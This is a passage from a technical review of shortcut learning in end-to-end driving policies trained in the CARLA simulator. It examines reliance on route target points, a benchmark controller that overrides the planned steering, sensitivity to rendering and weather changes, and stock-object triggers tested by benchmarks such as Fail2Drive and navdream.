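On a curve, a car that heads straight for the target point cuts the corner. If the car is about to make a quarter turn with a radius of 12 m and the point is at the end of the turn, the straight line to it is 17 m long and passes up to 3.5 m inside the curve, about the width of a lane. Where traffic drives on the right, a car that follows this line through a left turn ends up in the oncoming lane.

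### Why an allowed input can be a leak

CARLA bans privileged information and withholds its road map from entrants in the sensors track, yet the target points it gives them are in effect a sparse sample of that map. An undated announcement from the IEEE Signal Processing Society, *CARLA Autonomous Driving Challenge*, describes a stricter version of the contest, in which only entrants in the track with detailed maps received route positions and everyone else had to navigate by turn instructions.

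No current rule forbids using the route points. They still leak privileged information if the exact lane positions affect how a policy drives when it is supposed to find the lane with its sensors.

Real cars also navigate with maps and satellite positioning, so exact route points, like the simulator's road map, are privileged only to the extent that they are more accurate than what a real car has. The difference in accuracy depends on how well the map places each point and how well the car knows its own position.

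CARLA's map has no error. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) reports an average error of about 0.7 m in the car's position when it comes from a simulated satellite receiver with added random noise. A filter that combined the readings with a model of the car's motion reduced this to less than about 0.1 m. A car 2 m wide in a lane 3.5 m wide has 0.75 m to spare on each side, so the filtered position is accurate enough to keep it in its lane, while the raw position is barely accurate enough. A phone's satellite navigation is typically off by a few metres, so it can identify the street but not the lane.

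The filter's task was also easy because the noise was random. Averaging many readings reduces random noise but not a constant offset, such as one caused by a badly surveyed map. Jaeger and colleagues tuned the filter against the car's true positions, and they caution that real maps may be less accurate than CARLA's.

A real car can get close to this accuracy, but it may need its cameras to do so. *GPS Attack Detection and Mitigation for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes a CARLA test in which false satellite signals shifted the car's estimated position by about 2.4 m along each horizontal axis. Matching camera images to a map cut the errors to 0.24 m and 0.17 m. The car in that test located its lane from camera images, a step that a target point lets a CARLA policy skip.

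### Steering back to the route

Jaeger and colleagues began by asking why the best CARLA policies of the time completed most of the distance on routes of about 1.5 km. These policies had learned from fixed recordings of good driving, without the shifted and rotated examples that Chen and colleagues had used to teach recovery, so small steering errors should have compounded.

To find out why, they trained versions of TransFuser with different route guidance and tested them in two unfamiliar towns. The results are averages over three training runs. A deviation means the car strayed more than 30 m from the route, which ends the drive.

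| Guidance | Shifted and rotated training images | DS | Route completion | Deviations per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | no | 32 | 56% | 0.86 |
| Command | yes | 35 | 54% | 0.99 |
| Target point | no | 39 | 84% | 0.00 |

The difference in driving score is within the variation between training runs, but the differences in completion and deviations are not. AIM, a simpler camera-only policy, completed 50% of the distance with commands and 86% with target points. Its driving score hardly changed, at 27 and 26, probably because a car that drives further has time to commit more infractions.

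These results alone don't show how the policies use the points, because a point also marks which exit of a junction to take, and the command-guided policy might just have got lost more often. Jaeger and colleagues therefore forced the car out of its lane and looked at the paths the policies planned next. TransFuser and LAV planned paths towards the nearest target point. When the researchers steered the car onto the sidewalk, policies with target points drove back to the lane, while the command-guided TransFuser got stuck there.

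Moving the car changes both the camera image and the point's position relative to the car. Moving only the point would have been a cleaner test, but Jaeger and colleagues don't report that test. Still, the command-guided policy failed to recover from the same kind of situation, which is good evidence that the coordinates made the difference.

The final policy also steered to the same side as the target point 92% of the time, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the teacher did so 93% of the time. The teacher's path always runs through the next target point, so heading for a nearby point is nearly always correct in training, which is also why the policies learned to do it.

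### Distant points and cut corners

The shortcut helps as long as the next point is close. Jaeger and colleagues report an average spacing of 30 m and gaps of up to 50 m, but under CARLA's current rules the gaps can be hundreds of metres. When the next point lay far beyond a turn, TransFuser and TCP planned paths straight towards it and drove into the opposing lane.

TransFuser also outputs a map of the road around the car, and in the example that Jaeger and colleagues show, this map was quite accurate. The policy had perceived the road correctly but still planned a path that went off the road.

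They suspected the step in which TransFuser averages a grid of sensor features into a single list of numbers, which loses most of the information about where things are. *Trajectory-guided Control Prediction for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes a similar step in TCP, whose path-planning branch averages the image features and joins them to the speed, the command and the target coordinates. After averaging, the target point is probably the most precise location the planner has left.

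Jaeger and colleagues replaced the averaging with a transformer decoder, a network that can look up features at particular places in the grid. Route completion rose from 84% to 93%, and collisions with fixed objects fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Adding shifted and rotated training images reduced these collisions further, to 0.10 per kilometre. Fixed objects stood only outside the lanes in these tests, so fewer collisions with them mean the car stayed in its lane more reliably.

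Since nothing blocked the lanes and the cars drove at less than 35 km/h, heading for a nearby target point was seldom dangerous. This changed with CARLA's second leaderboard, where a construction site or a parked vehicle can stand between the car and the point.

### LEAD's changes to the route guidance

TransFuser v5 already had the transformer decoder, but Nguyen and colleagues found that it still depended too much on target points, even after they retrained it on the LEAD teacher's driving. If the point was far away or in an odd position, such as behind the car in a roundabout, the model no longer planned a coherent path. The car also still steered hard toward points in the next lane or inside an obstacle. Both failures occurred in clear weather and light traffic, so poor visibility was not the cause.

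Nguyen and colleagues blamed the last stage of the planner, a gated recurrent unit (GRU). This small network refines the planned path step by step, and in TransFuser v5 it started from the target point. Six much larger layers had already computed a path from the sensor data without using the target point. The GRU had only 64 internal values for combining that path with the target point. They argue that it therefore relied on the stronger signal, the target point.

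The design also separated steering from speed, because only the path depended on the target point. The two still matched while the car was on the route, but once it had left the route, it could turn sharply towards the point at a speed that did not suit the turn.

Nguyen and colleagues removed the GRU and fed the target point into the earlier layers, alongside the sensor features. They then replaced the single point with three (the previous, current and next) and made the guidance switch to the next point sooner.

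| Route guidance | Longest6 v2 DS | Bench2Drive DS |
|---|---|---|
| One point, added late through the GRU | 34.05 | 84.94 |
| One point, added early, no GRU | 40.70 | 87.26 |
| Three points, added early, no GRU | 42.13 | 89.29 |

On Longest6 v2, most of the gain came from removing the GRU. The further 1.4-point gain from using three target points is smaller than the variation between training runs there, although the 2.0-point gain on Bench2Drive is not. Nguyen and colleagues note that earlier attempts to supply denser guidance had limited success, and they conclude that both the amount of guidance and where it enters the network matter.

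Part of the gain may have little to do with target points, because a GRU may be a poor choice for producing a plan. Gerstenecker and colleagues compared nine ways of producing a plan in PlanT 2.0, and a linear layer generally beat a GRU there too. PlanT 2.0 takes exact object data as input, so better use of camera and lidar features can't explain the linear layer's advantage there.

One side effect does suggest that the old policy relied on the target points, however. Route deviations increased, while most other kinds of infraction became rarer. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the car no longer snaps back towards the points after leaving the route. If the old policy had been finding its way back using its view of the road, weakening the influence of the points should not have made it stray more often. The result fits the earlier experiment, in which a policy without target points often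 left the route and did not return.

The new policy therefore drives better overall but has lost some of its ability to recover, and it has not fully learned to recover by perception instead. Its training recordings contain only driving on the route, so it has few chances to learn this.

*DriveZero* (2026) describes a training method that could also loosen the link between route points and lane centres, by changing the points. Its teacher receives two goal points. During training, half of the goals stay at their recorded positions and the other half move to the centre of a nearby lane. The method chooses that lane centre at random from the four closest within 20 m, with weight (1 − d/20)² for one d metres away, so a centre at 5 m is 2.25 times as likely as one at 10 m. A goal can therefore be off centre or in a neighbouring lane, which should make the teacher less likely to use it to locate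 its own lane.

### A controller that overrules the policy

Route coordinates can also affect the driving without passing through the policy, because the controller that turns a planned path into steering can use them. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that Bench2Drive's default controller sometimes steers towards the target point instead of following the planned path.

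The controller calculates one steering angle towards a point about 4 m along the policy's path and another towards the target point. It uses the second angle whenever that angle is smaller, or when the car is far off its intended course. This rule was meant to steady the car on straight roads and help it with sudden turns, but in some scenarios the controller overrode the policy in more than half of the frames.

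This can help or hurt. Suppose a policy drifts and plans to steer 10 degrees towards the curb, while the target point is 1 degree off straight ahead. The controller uses 1 degree, which hides the policy's mistake. But if the policy plans the same 10 degrees to get around a stopped car, the controller still uses 1 degree and the vehicle heads towards it.

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues tested the effect on UniAD and VAD, two widely cited camera-based policies, using Dev10, a set of ten Bench2Drive routes. They also ran a baseline that uses no sensor input, drives at a constant 5 m/s and steers toward the target point.

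| Driver | Controller | DS | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind baseline | steers at the target point | 48.57 | 20% |
| UniAD | default | 53.42 | 30% |
| UniAD | never overrules the policy | 19.76 | 0% |
| VAD | default | 52.37 | 30% |
| VAD | never overrules the policy | 52.49 | 30% |

UniAD and VAD looked equally good under the default controller, but without the controller's help, UniAD lost almost two thirds of its score while VAD's stayed the same. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues noticed that UniAD perceives its surroundings well but its planner makes little use of what it perceives, which may explain the difference.

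The blind baseline scored within five points of both policies under the default controller. Exact route points and a slow, steady speed are enough to reach a driving score of about 50 on these routes, so a score at that level is not evidence of perception.

UniAD's drop came from a dependence in the test software, not in the network, so it is not evidence of a learned shortcut. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues list UniAD and VAD among the policies that navigate by commands. The score of such a policy may depend partly on coordinates even if the policy never receives any.

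They found a second fault that worked against the policies. The target point was usually about 5 m ahead in the training data, but its median distance in the tests was 64.6 m for UniAD and 16.6 m for VAD. The command comes from the same place on the route as the point, so it could also change at the wrong moment. Correcting this in addition to the controller change raised UniAD's score to 26.06 and VAD's to 59.32 on Dev10.

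With both corrections, UniAD scored 37.58 DS and VAD scored 46.18 across all 220 routes. The benchmark's first published scores were 45.81 for UniAD and 42.35 for VAD, so the corrections appear to reverse the ranking. UniAD's score also fell much less across the 220 routes than on Dev10, which suggests that Dev10's ten routes exaggerate the effect, though different groups produced the original and corrected scores.

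Only policies that use the default controller can benefit from its steering. Of the eight drivers that Aghajanzadeh and colleagues tested, only UniAD and VAD used that controller, so this fault does not affect TransFuser v6's score. The researchers did not check whether the other six had trained with target points at distances different from those in the test.

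## Rendered camera images and changes of appearance

Route points let a policy steer without finding its lane in the camera image. A policy that does use the image can still depend on how the simulator draws it, such as the exact gray of the asphalt. This dependence causes errors under an appearance shift, when a scene looks different but the correct action stays the same.

### How a game engine draws a camera frame

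A game engine stores each object as a mesh of triangles with pictures, called textures, wrapped around it. To draw a frame, the engine goes through roughly four steps:

1. It places the meshes, the lamps and the sun in one 3D scene.
2. It projects the triangles onto a flat image, as an ideal pinhole camera would, and keeps the nearest surface at each pixel.
3. It calculates each pixel's color from the texture, the material and the light that reaches the surface.
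4. It applies post-processing effects to the picture, such as a glow around bright lamps.

A real camera's lens bends and scatters the light, and its sensor collects that light over a period of time, with random errors. A processor then takes this imperfect image, fills in missing colors, reduces the noise, and sharpens and compresses the result. The rendering engine instead starts from a clean picture and adds simulated flaws at the end.

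An early edition of CARLA's *Cameras and sensors* lists six such effects: dark borders, grain, glow, automatic exposure, lens flare, and blur for objects that are very near or far. The imitations were simple at first. In the version 0.9.6 edition of CARLA's *Cameras and sensors*, motion blur has a fixed default strength of 0.45. The current camera code, CARLA's *SceneCaptureSensor.cpp* (2026), calculates the blur from the exposure time:

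t = N² / 2^EV

blur = t / Δ

Here N is the f-number of the lens (2 by default), EV is the scene brightness on a logarithmic scale, and Δ is the time between frames. The code keeps the exposure time t between 0.05 and 20 milliseconds. In bright sun, with an EV of 15, the exposure lasts 0.12 milliseconds. On a dark street, with an EV of 5, the formula gives 125 milliseconds, so the code uses the upper limit of 20. A street lamp that crosses the image at 500 pixels per second then leaves a streak 10 pixels long, but it stays sharp by day.

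### What a policy could learn from rendered images

Most CARLA experiments take their weather and lighting from a short list of presets. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes studies that train in mild presets and test in heavy rain or at sunset, and one that trains in the late evening and tests at clear noon. With few presets in training, the road surface appears in only a few ranges of color, so a policy could recognise the road by color instead of shape. Chen and colleagues' weather comparison, described below, is good evidence that a driving policy can depend on the weather it was trained in, although it doesn't identify which cue the policy uses.

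Towns may also have a recognisable look. CARLA's *release 0.9.6* (2019) gave each town its own default weather, and the current camera code copies some image settings from the map. A policy could identify the town by its tint and then rely on memorised streets. There seems to be no direct test of this.

Every simulated stop sign of one model has exactly the same texture. *Fail2Drive* (2026) includes a test that puts other textures on stop signs. Three of the four policies stopped as reliably as before. The fourth, a camera-based policy called SimLingo, committed stop-sign infractions in 33% of scenarios, up from 6%. The sign's shape and position did not change, so SimLingo must have depended to some extent on the sign's surface. The new textures may also have made the sign harder to read, although the other policies stopped no less reliably.

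The simulated camera also has ideal optics and sits at the same height on every car. In *Learning by cheating*, the camera is 1.4 m above the ground and its focal length works out to 192 pixels. On a flat road, a spot that appears r rows below the horizon is 192 × 1.4 / r metres away, or 13.4 m for r = 20. Chen and colleagues built this rule into their student, and other networks could learn it from data. If the car's nose dips by 1 degree, the same spot appears about 3.4 rows higher and the rule gives 16.1 m. On a real car, a camera mounted with the same tilt would cause this error all the time. None of the studies discussed here tests how much driving policies depend on such a rule.

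A policy trained on noise-free images could learn to use details that real camera noise would hide, such as the color of a distant traffic light only two pixels wide. This is hard to test because adding noise also removes information, so a drop in performance doesn't show that the policy had learned to depend on unrealistically clean images.

Some regularities are software artefacts. According to a comment in the camera code, a newly created camera starts at a default exposure and, unless the software corrects for this, takes seconds to adapt, with a flash of white sky. Recorded drives usually begin with the car at a standstill, so a policy could in principle learn to pull away when the sky is white, even though a driver would consider that irrelevant.

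### A student and its teacher in new weather

The cleanest comparison is in the NoCrash results of Chen and colleagues. Chen and colleagues trained their camera-based student in four weathers: clear noon, clear noon after rain, heavy rain at noon, and clear sunset. The test added two new weathers, sunset after rain and soft rain at sunset. The table gives the success rate in the test town, first in the training weathers and then in the new ones.

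| Traffic | Student, CARLA 0.9.5 | Student, CARLA 0.9.6 | Teacher, CARLA 0.9.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% → 100% | 100% → 70% | 100% → 100% |
| Regular | 96% → 94% | 94% → 62% | 95% → 93% |
| Dense | 89% → 85% | 51% → 39% | 46% → 45% |

The row without traffic matters most because there were no other cars or pedestrians whose behavior could have differed between runs. The teacher drives the same routes as the student and turns its waypoints into steering and braking with the same kind of controller. But it reads the simulator's map, which has no channel for weather, so its input is the same in rain and sunshine. If the new weather had made the routes harder in some way other than changing the images, for example by making the road slippery, the teacher should have done worse too. The student's 30-point fall must therefore come from how it interpreted the images.

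With traffic, new weather still cut the student's successes by between a quarter and a third. Its success rate in dense traffic fell by only 12 points because traffic already made the student fail about half the routes in familiar weather.

The two new weathers combined wet roads with sunset, conditions the student had seen only separately in training. The student drove 25 routes in each new weather and failed 15 of the 50 drives.

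On the other benchmark, CoRL2017, the student completed every navigation route without traffic in new weather, in the same town and the same CARLA version. Both benchmarks include soft rain at sunset, but the other new weather in CoRL2017 is a cloudy noon after rain instead of a sunset after rain. If soft rain was harmless in both tests, all 15 failures happened at sunset after rain, when a low sun shines on a wet road. Reflections are a plausible cause, since Zhang, Liniger and colleagues later found that badly rendered puddles made a camera-based student stop. But CoRL2017 doesn't count collisions, so the student may have hit things in both tests and lost points in only one. Chen and colleagues report the average over the two weathers, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

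The comparison also doesn't prove that the student used a shortcut. The student may have relied on the color of the road, or the glare may have hidden the lane markings. A person driving from the same images would have been a useful control.

### Why the older renderer showed no fall

On CARLA 0.9.5, the student completed all the empty routes in both old and new weather. Chen and colleagues note that version 0.9.6 changed the rendering engine and the pedestrians, but they do not explain the difference in results. Pedestrians cannot be the reason on empty roads. CARLA's developers promised better visual quality in 0.9.6, which suggests that the new weathers looked much like the old ones in the earlier renderer.

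Other policies' results on the older versions only partly support this. CILRS, the direct-imitation policy, completed 51% of the empty routes in the training weathers and 90% in the new ones. The new weathers were evidently easy for it, perhaps because the training set included heavy rain and the test set only soft rain. But an earlier policy, CIL, fell from 48% to 24%, so the older renderer's weathers differed enough to lower some policies' completion rates.

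Chen and colleagues also trained the 0.9.6 student separately, on more frames and with different training settings, and they tested one trained student per version. The renderer is the most likely cause of the difference, but this comparison doesn't isolate it the way the teacher isolates perception.

CARLA's appearance has since changed again. *CARLA 0.10.0 Release with Unreal Engine 5.5!* (MattRoweEAIF, 2024) announced a new engine with more realistic lighting and more detailed surfaces, while later releases in the 0.9 series still use the old engine. A policy that tolerates new weather in one engine may not tolerate it in the other.

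### Changing only the appearance

The weather presets in CARLA change a scene's look and leave the streets alone. With real recordings this is harder, because a rainy test set usually comes from different roads as well. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Constant Eye*, describe the problem by splitting the probability of a scene S into two factors:

P(S) = P(A | G) · P(G)

G is the geometry of the scene, meaning the road and the objects on it, and A is their appearance. An ordinary test on unfamiliar data changes both. An appearance-only test changes A but keeps G fixed, so the correct path stays the same and any loss of performance comes from the change in appearance.

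The logic holds only if the edit does not move the curb, erase a pedestrian, or hide anything important. The edit also should not change what a good driver would do, and it is debatable whether adding snow meets that condition.

Wang and colleagues built such a test, called navdream. They took 2,304 scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark made from real driving recordings, and used an image generator to restyle each one in ten ways:

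- heavy rain, heavy snow and light dust
- dawn, dusk and dappled light
- a vintage photo and a toy-like CARLA rendering
- motion blur and digital noise

Three camera views per scene made 69,120 images. The test is open-loop, and the benchmark scores each four-second plan from 0 to 100. The benchmark multiplies penalties for collisions, leaving the road, driving in the wrong direction and running red lights by an average of progress, safety margin, lane keeping and comfort.

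Wang and colleagues tested three planners. LTF predicts one path directly, DiffusionDrive refines noisy paths step by step, and GTRS-Dense scores a large set of ready-made paths and picks the best. They tested each in three versions: the ordinary planner, one trained on additional restyled images, and one with a frozen general-purpose vision network. The scores for restyled images cover only the five styles that no version was trained on.

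| Planner | Version | Original images | Restyled images | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | ordinary | 84.5 | 76.0 | 8.5 |
| LTF | restyled training images | 85.2 | 81.9 | 3.3 |
| LTF | frozen vision network | 85.7 | 84.8 | 0.9 |
| DiffusionDrive | ordinary | 87.3 | 80.4 | 6.9 |
| DiffusionDrive | restyled training images | 86.6 | 82.0 | 4.6 |
| DiffusionDrive | frozen vision network | 87.3 | 86.7 | 0.6 |
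| GTRS-Dense | ordinary | 87.9 | 82.9 | 5.0 |
| GTRS-Dense | restyled training images | 87.9 | 85.2 | 2.7 |
| GTRS-Dense | frozen vision network | 87.8 | 87.2 | 0.6 |

The average scores of all three ordinary planners fell by 6 to 10 percent. Wang and colleagues call this a catastrophic collapse, which is too strong for a loss of that size, but individual plans can be much worse than the average. In one snowy scene, LTF planned a path off the road and into the curb.

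The generator is assumed to have left the geometry almost unchanged, and the planners with frozen vision networks are the best check on this. If the restyling had moved the lanes or hidden the cars, those planners should have failed too. They lost less than one point, so the images must still have contained nearly everything a planner needed. These planners serve as a control, like the map-reading teacher in Chen and colleagues' test, although the teacher is a stricter control because it sees no pixels.

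Caution in bad weather could explain why GTRS-Dense, one of the ordinary planners, had its progress score fall from 81.8 to 75.9, since a driver who slows down in snow makes less progress. It wouldn't explain why the planner's scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road also fell slightly.

The source images and the ordinary planners' training images are all real, so Navdream measures reliance on appearance in general, not on rendering specifically. The toy-like style comes closest to a rendering test, but Wang and colleagues don't report results for each style. Even if they did, testing on real photos that look like CARLA would measure transfer from the road to the simulator, which is the opposite of sim-to-real transfer.

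### How much should lighting matter?

A fall in score is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore compare a change that shouldn't matter with one that often should. They took real street images with a pedestrian near the car's path and edited each in two ways. One edit deleted the pedestrian. The other made the image look like night by darkening it, reducing its color saturation, and adding a blue tint and some noise. An independent detector still found the pedestrian in 90% of the darkened images, but in only 8.5% of the images with the pedestrian deleted.

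For each of six policies, they measured how far the planned path moved under each edit:

ratio = (average shift when the pedestrian disappears) / (average shift when the light changes)

A policy that responds to pedestrians and ignores lighting would have a ratio far above 1. The six policies had ratios between 0.23 and 0.47. SimLingo, which was trained in CARLA, had a ratio of 0.23, but so did LTF and DiffusionDrive, which were trained on real images.

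A low ratio can mean that a policy reacts too much to the light or too little to the pedestrian, and both seem true here. In some scenes, the car also had no reason to react to the pedestrian, which lowers the ratio even if the policy is not at fault.

The direction of the changes is more worrying. In the dark images, DiffusionDrive planned to drive 37% faster, SimLingo 16% and LTF 12%, and their planned paths passed 24 to 47 cm closer to the pedestrian, which caution cannot explain. DiffusionDriveV2, the only one of the six policies that also used lidar, planned to drive 8% slower. The edit did not change the lidar data, so lidar may have made the policy less sensitive to the change in the images, but the policies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

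Both this test and navdream are open-loop, so a shifted plan can never cause a crash. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, ran closed-loop tests in VISTA, a simulator built from real recordings. Going from day to night reduced their policies' success by an average of 31%, as much as going from the countryside to a city. Going from dry weather to rain reduced it by only 7%. However, the test scenes were different from the training scenes and matched them only in broad categories such as "rural" and "summer", so the tests did not isolate the effect of appearance.

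### Showing the policy more kinds of image

The easiest remedy is image augmentation, which alters the training images at random. Chen and colleagues blurred the student's images, added noise, deleted pixels and shifted the colors. The student still lost 30 points in new weather on CARLA 0.9.6. They did not train a student without augmentation, so the augmentation may have prevented a larger drop. But random changes to pixels don't produce reflections on a wet road, which depend on the position of the sun and the shape of the surface.

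Domain randomization goes further by training the policy on many versions of the scene itself, with varied weather, light and textures. This is meant to stop any single look from predicting the right action, so that the policy has to use what the versions have in common. In a simulator, making these versions takes little more than changing settings. Wang and colleagues imitated domain randomization for real images by training on five of their ten styles.

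Randomization can only cover variations that someone thought of. A developer who varies rain, fog and sunlight may never think of smoke or a dirty lens. Wang and colleagues similarly conclude that a planner trained with randomization mostly learns the particular styles in its training data.

Their own results partly address this concern, since training on some variations evidently helps with others. When planners trained on five styles were tested on the other five, the fall was still 61% smaller for LTF, 33% smaller for DiffusionDrive and 46% smaller for GTRS-Dense. But the held-out styles may resemble the training styles, as dawn resembles dusk. The same image generator also produced all ten styles, so the planners may have partly adapted to the generator. And navdream contains only variations that someone thought of, so it cannot show how a planner would perform on others.

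Mallak and Maalouf found a similar benefit from varied training data in VISTA. A policy trained only on rural summer days succeeded in 60.6% of its drives on urban summer days. Adding rural nights to the training data raised this to 70.1%, although the data still included no city driving. Success on rural summer days fell only from 100% to 98.3%.

A third remedy is to translate rendered images into more realistic ones before training. MattRoweEAIF (2025), in *CARLA 0.9.16 Release*, announced that CARLA now includes Cosmos Transfer1, an NVIDIA model that restyles the simulator's output from a text prompt. It can change the weather, light, vehicles and architecture. The announcement gives no driving results, so the model's effect on driving policies is unknown. Unlike ordinary rendering, translation can create a mismatch between an image and its training label, for example by turning a red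 light green or painting over a distant cyclist.

### Frozen vision features

The planners that did best on navdream were never trained on restyled images. Their vision network was DINOv3, which was trained on a huge collection of general images without human labels. Wang and colleagues froze its weights, so driving data could not change them, and trained only the layers that turn its output into a path.

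The frozen network was much larger than LTF's original one, so size might explain the improvement. A smaller experiment with a single version of DINOv3 removes that doubt:

| DINOv3 during driver training | Original images | Restyled images |
|---|---|---|
| Weights free to change | 86.4 | 79.9 |
| Weights frozen | 86.4 | 84.5 |

The two planners did equally well on the original images, but on the restyled images the one with trainable weights lost 6.5 points and the one with frozen weights lost 1.9. Good general features were therefore not enough by themselves to handle the change in appearance. Training them on driving data made them more dependent on how that data looked and added only 0.4 points on NAVSIM's standard test.

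Frozen features helped even more in Mallak and Maalouf's closed-loop tests. The table shows the average success rate in unfamiliar conditions and the time per decision.

| Vision network | Success rate | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, no pretraining | 40.4% | about 7 ms |
| Transformer, no pretraining | 57.2% | 17 ms |
| Frozen DINO | 84.0% | about 40 ms |
| Frozen CLIP | 86.4% | about 67 ms |
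| Frozen BLIP-2 | 88.5% | 2,355 ms |

VISTA runs at 30 frames per second, which leaves 33 milliseconds to process each frame. DINO takes slightly longer than that on the hardware used, and BLIP-2 would make a real car react more than two seconds late. Each test drive lasted less than seven seconds, so these success rates are weak evidence of performance on longer trips.

Freezing helps only if the features are already good. *FROST-Drive* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared vision networks of equal size on Waymo's recordings of rare road situations, scoring them out of 10. A network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos, scored 7.39 when frozen and 7.79 when fine-tuned on driving data. One from a large vision-language model scored 8.17 when frozen and 8.13 when fine-tuned. In this comparison, the choice of pretraining mattered far more than freezing. The test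 changed the situations as well as the look of the images, so the result doesn't contradict navdream, where freezing made a large difference.

Freezing the network doesn't rule out visual shortcuts, though Wang and colleagues also write that it prevents the planner from exploiting them. A frozen network still produces different features for a traffic cone and an empty road, and the trainable layers after it can still learn to swerve at any cone, as PlanT 2.0 did. Frozen features make the cone easier to recognise in snow or at dusk, but the planner still has to learn what the cone means.

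## Familiar objects and layouts as triggers for driving manoeuvres

The planner PlanT 2.0 swerved at traffic cones outside its lane, so the trigger was the familiar object rather than a blocked lane. Sensor-based policies can learn such triggers too.

Let K mean that a familiar cue, such as a cone, is present, and B that the lane ahead is blocked. In CARLA's standard obstacle scenarios the two go together:

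P(B | K) ≈ 1 and P(K | B) ≈ 1

A policy that swerves whenever a familiar cue is present (K) matches its teacher about as closely as one that swerves whenever the lane is blocked (B), so the training loss does little to favour either. The policies behave differently only when the cue or the blockage is present without the other. The cue-driven policy hits an unfamiliar object that blocks the lane, and it swerves unnecessarily when a familiar cue stands beside an open lane.

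### Scripts and stock objects

CARLA's scripted scenarios place a few stock objects in much the same arrangement each time. *Fail2Drive*, a benchmark that Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz released in April 2026, is designed to change several of these regularities.

| In CARLA's standard scenarios | A rule that is good enough in training | Change in Fail2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| A parked car that blocks the lane always has the same position | Steer around a car in that position | The car stands at another angle or place |
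| A construction site always has the same sign and cones | Change lanes at the sign or the cones | Parts are missing, or the site is in another lane |
| Pedestrians appear only when a scenario needs them | Slow down for any pedestrian | A crowd stands on the sidewalk |
| Only emergency vehicles take the car's right of way | Give way to emergency vehicles | An ordinary car does it |
| The car can get past every obstacle | Never stop and wait for one to go away | An obstacle closes the whole road |

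The usual benchmarks cannot expose such rules because, according to the *Fail2Drive* project page, CARLA uses the same scenarios for training and testing.

The teacher's lane changes are nearly identical, which narrows the data further, and the training set contains only successful drives. Gerstenecker and colleagues found that PlanT 2.0 therefore had no examples of how to act around a collision, and it often kept accelerating after one.

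### One hundred pairs of routes

Fail2Drive has 200 short routes in Town13, averaging 219 m and grouped into 100 pairs. One route in each pair uses a standard CARLA scenario or an ordinary stretch of road, and the other introduces one of 17 new kinds of scenario at the same place with the same traffic. Since both routes use the same streets, a policy's familiarity with the town cannot explain why it does worse on one of them. The rules forbid training on the new scenarios and objects.

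The researchers tested seven learned policies, mostly with their original weights, and averaged three runs of each. They also extended PDM-Lite with rules for the new scenarios, to check that a car could complete the routes. The table gives success rates.

| Driver | Input | Familiar routes | Changed routes | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | one camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
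| Orion | six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | one camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | exact object list | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| Extended PDM-Lite | ground truth | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

The headline drop of 22.8% is the mean of the seven learned policies' relative drops in success rate. Their average success rate fell 15 points, from 63% to 48%. Three of the seven failed about half or more of the familiar routes, and the mean relative drop for the other four is 26%.

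PlanT 2.0 did best of the learned policies on familiar routes, but with new objects it fell below TransFuser++, which has to detect objects with its sensors. The appearance of the new objects cannot explain the drop, because PlanT 2.0 receives only each object's type, bounding box and speed.

The extended PDM-Lite is good evidence that the routes are drivable. It doesn't show that a camera would be enough, because it reads exact positions and follows rules written for these scenarios. A failure by such a driver would be much weaker evidence that a route can't be driven. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) put a vending machine at the edge of a lane, leaving at least 2.32 m free for a car 1.84 m wide, and the same rule-based driver hit the machine in all 36 runs.

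### Where the policies held up

Fail2Drive sorts the new scenarios into four categories and combines driving score and success rate into their harmonic mean:

HM = 2 · DS · SR / (DS + SR)

This is zero if a policy completes no route successfully. The table shows the relative change in HM for the four stronger policies.

| Category | HiP-AD | SimLingo | TransFuser++ | PlanT 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
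| Ignoring irrelevant objects | +4.1% | −5.9% | −2.2% | −13.7% | −4.4% |
| Braking for unfamiliar causes | −5.6% | −9.0% | −7.8% | −6.2% | −7.2% |
| Steering around unfamiliar obstacles | −27.1% | −32.2% | −30.6% | −44.4% | −33.6% |
| New behavior, such as waiting at a closed road | −46.6% | −64.2% | −43.9% | −59.7% | −53.6% |

The policies mostly still braked when an animal crossed the road instead of a pedestrian, or when the car ahead braked without brake lights. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD responded more reliably to deer and zebras than to pigs and crocodiles, and HiP-AD tended to draw its pedestrian box around an animal's legs. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 had more collisions when the vehicle that took their right of way was an ordinary car rather than an emergency vehicle. SimLingo still recognised altered stop signs but stopped too far from the line, so its infraction count overstates the problem.

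In one class, similar to the parked van example, a pedestrian steps out from behind an object that never hides pedestrians in standard CARLA. The small loss for braking as a whole suggests that the policies do not depend heavily on the usual hiding places, but it is an average over several classes and could mask a larger loss in this one.

The good results with irrelevant objects need more careful interpretation because the right response in these scenarios is to keep driving, for instance past a picture of a child on a bus stop. A policy that ignores everything unfamiliar scores perfectly here but crashes into unfamiliar obstacles, so the same behaviour can produce both the best and the worst results in the table.

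Tests that put a familiar cue in the wrong place are more informative. When the construction site stood in a neighbouring lane, PlanT 2.0 made a full evasive manoeuvre, and it did the same for a mailbox on the centre line. SimLingo slowed and prepared to change lanes but usually drove on. Both drove about 10% slower across this category, while HiP-AD and TransFuser++ kept their speed. The responses of HiP-AD and TransFuser++ fit a rule of changing lanes when a familiar object is in its usual position relative to their own lane, not whenever a cone appears.

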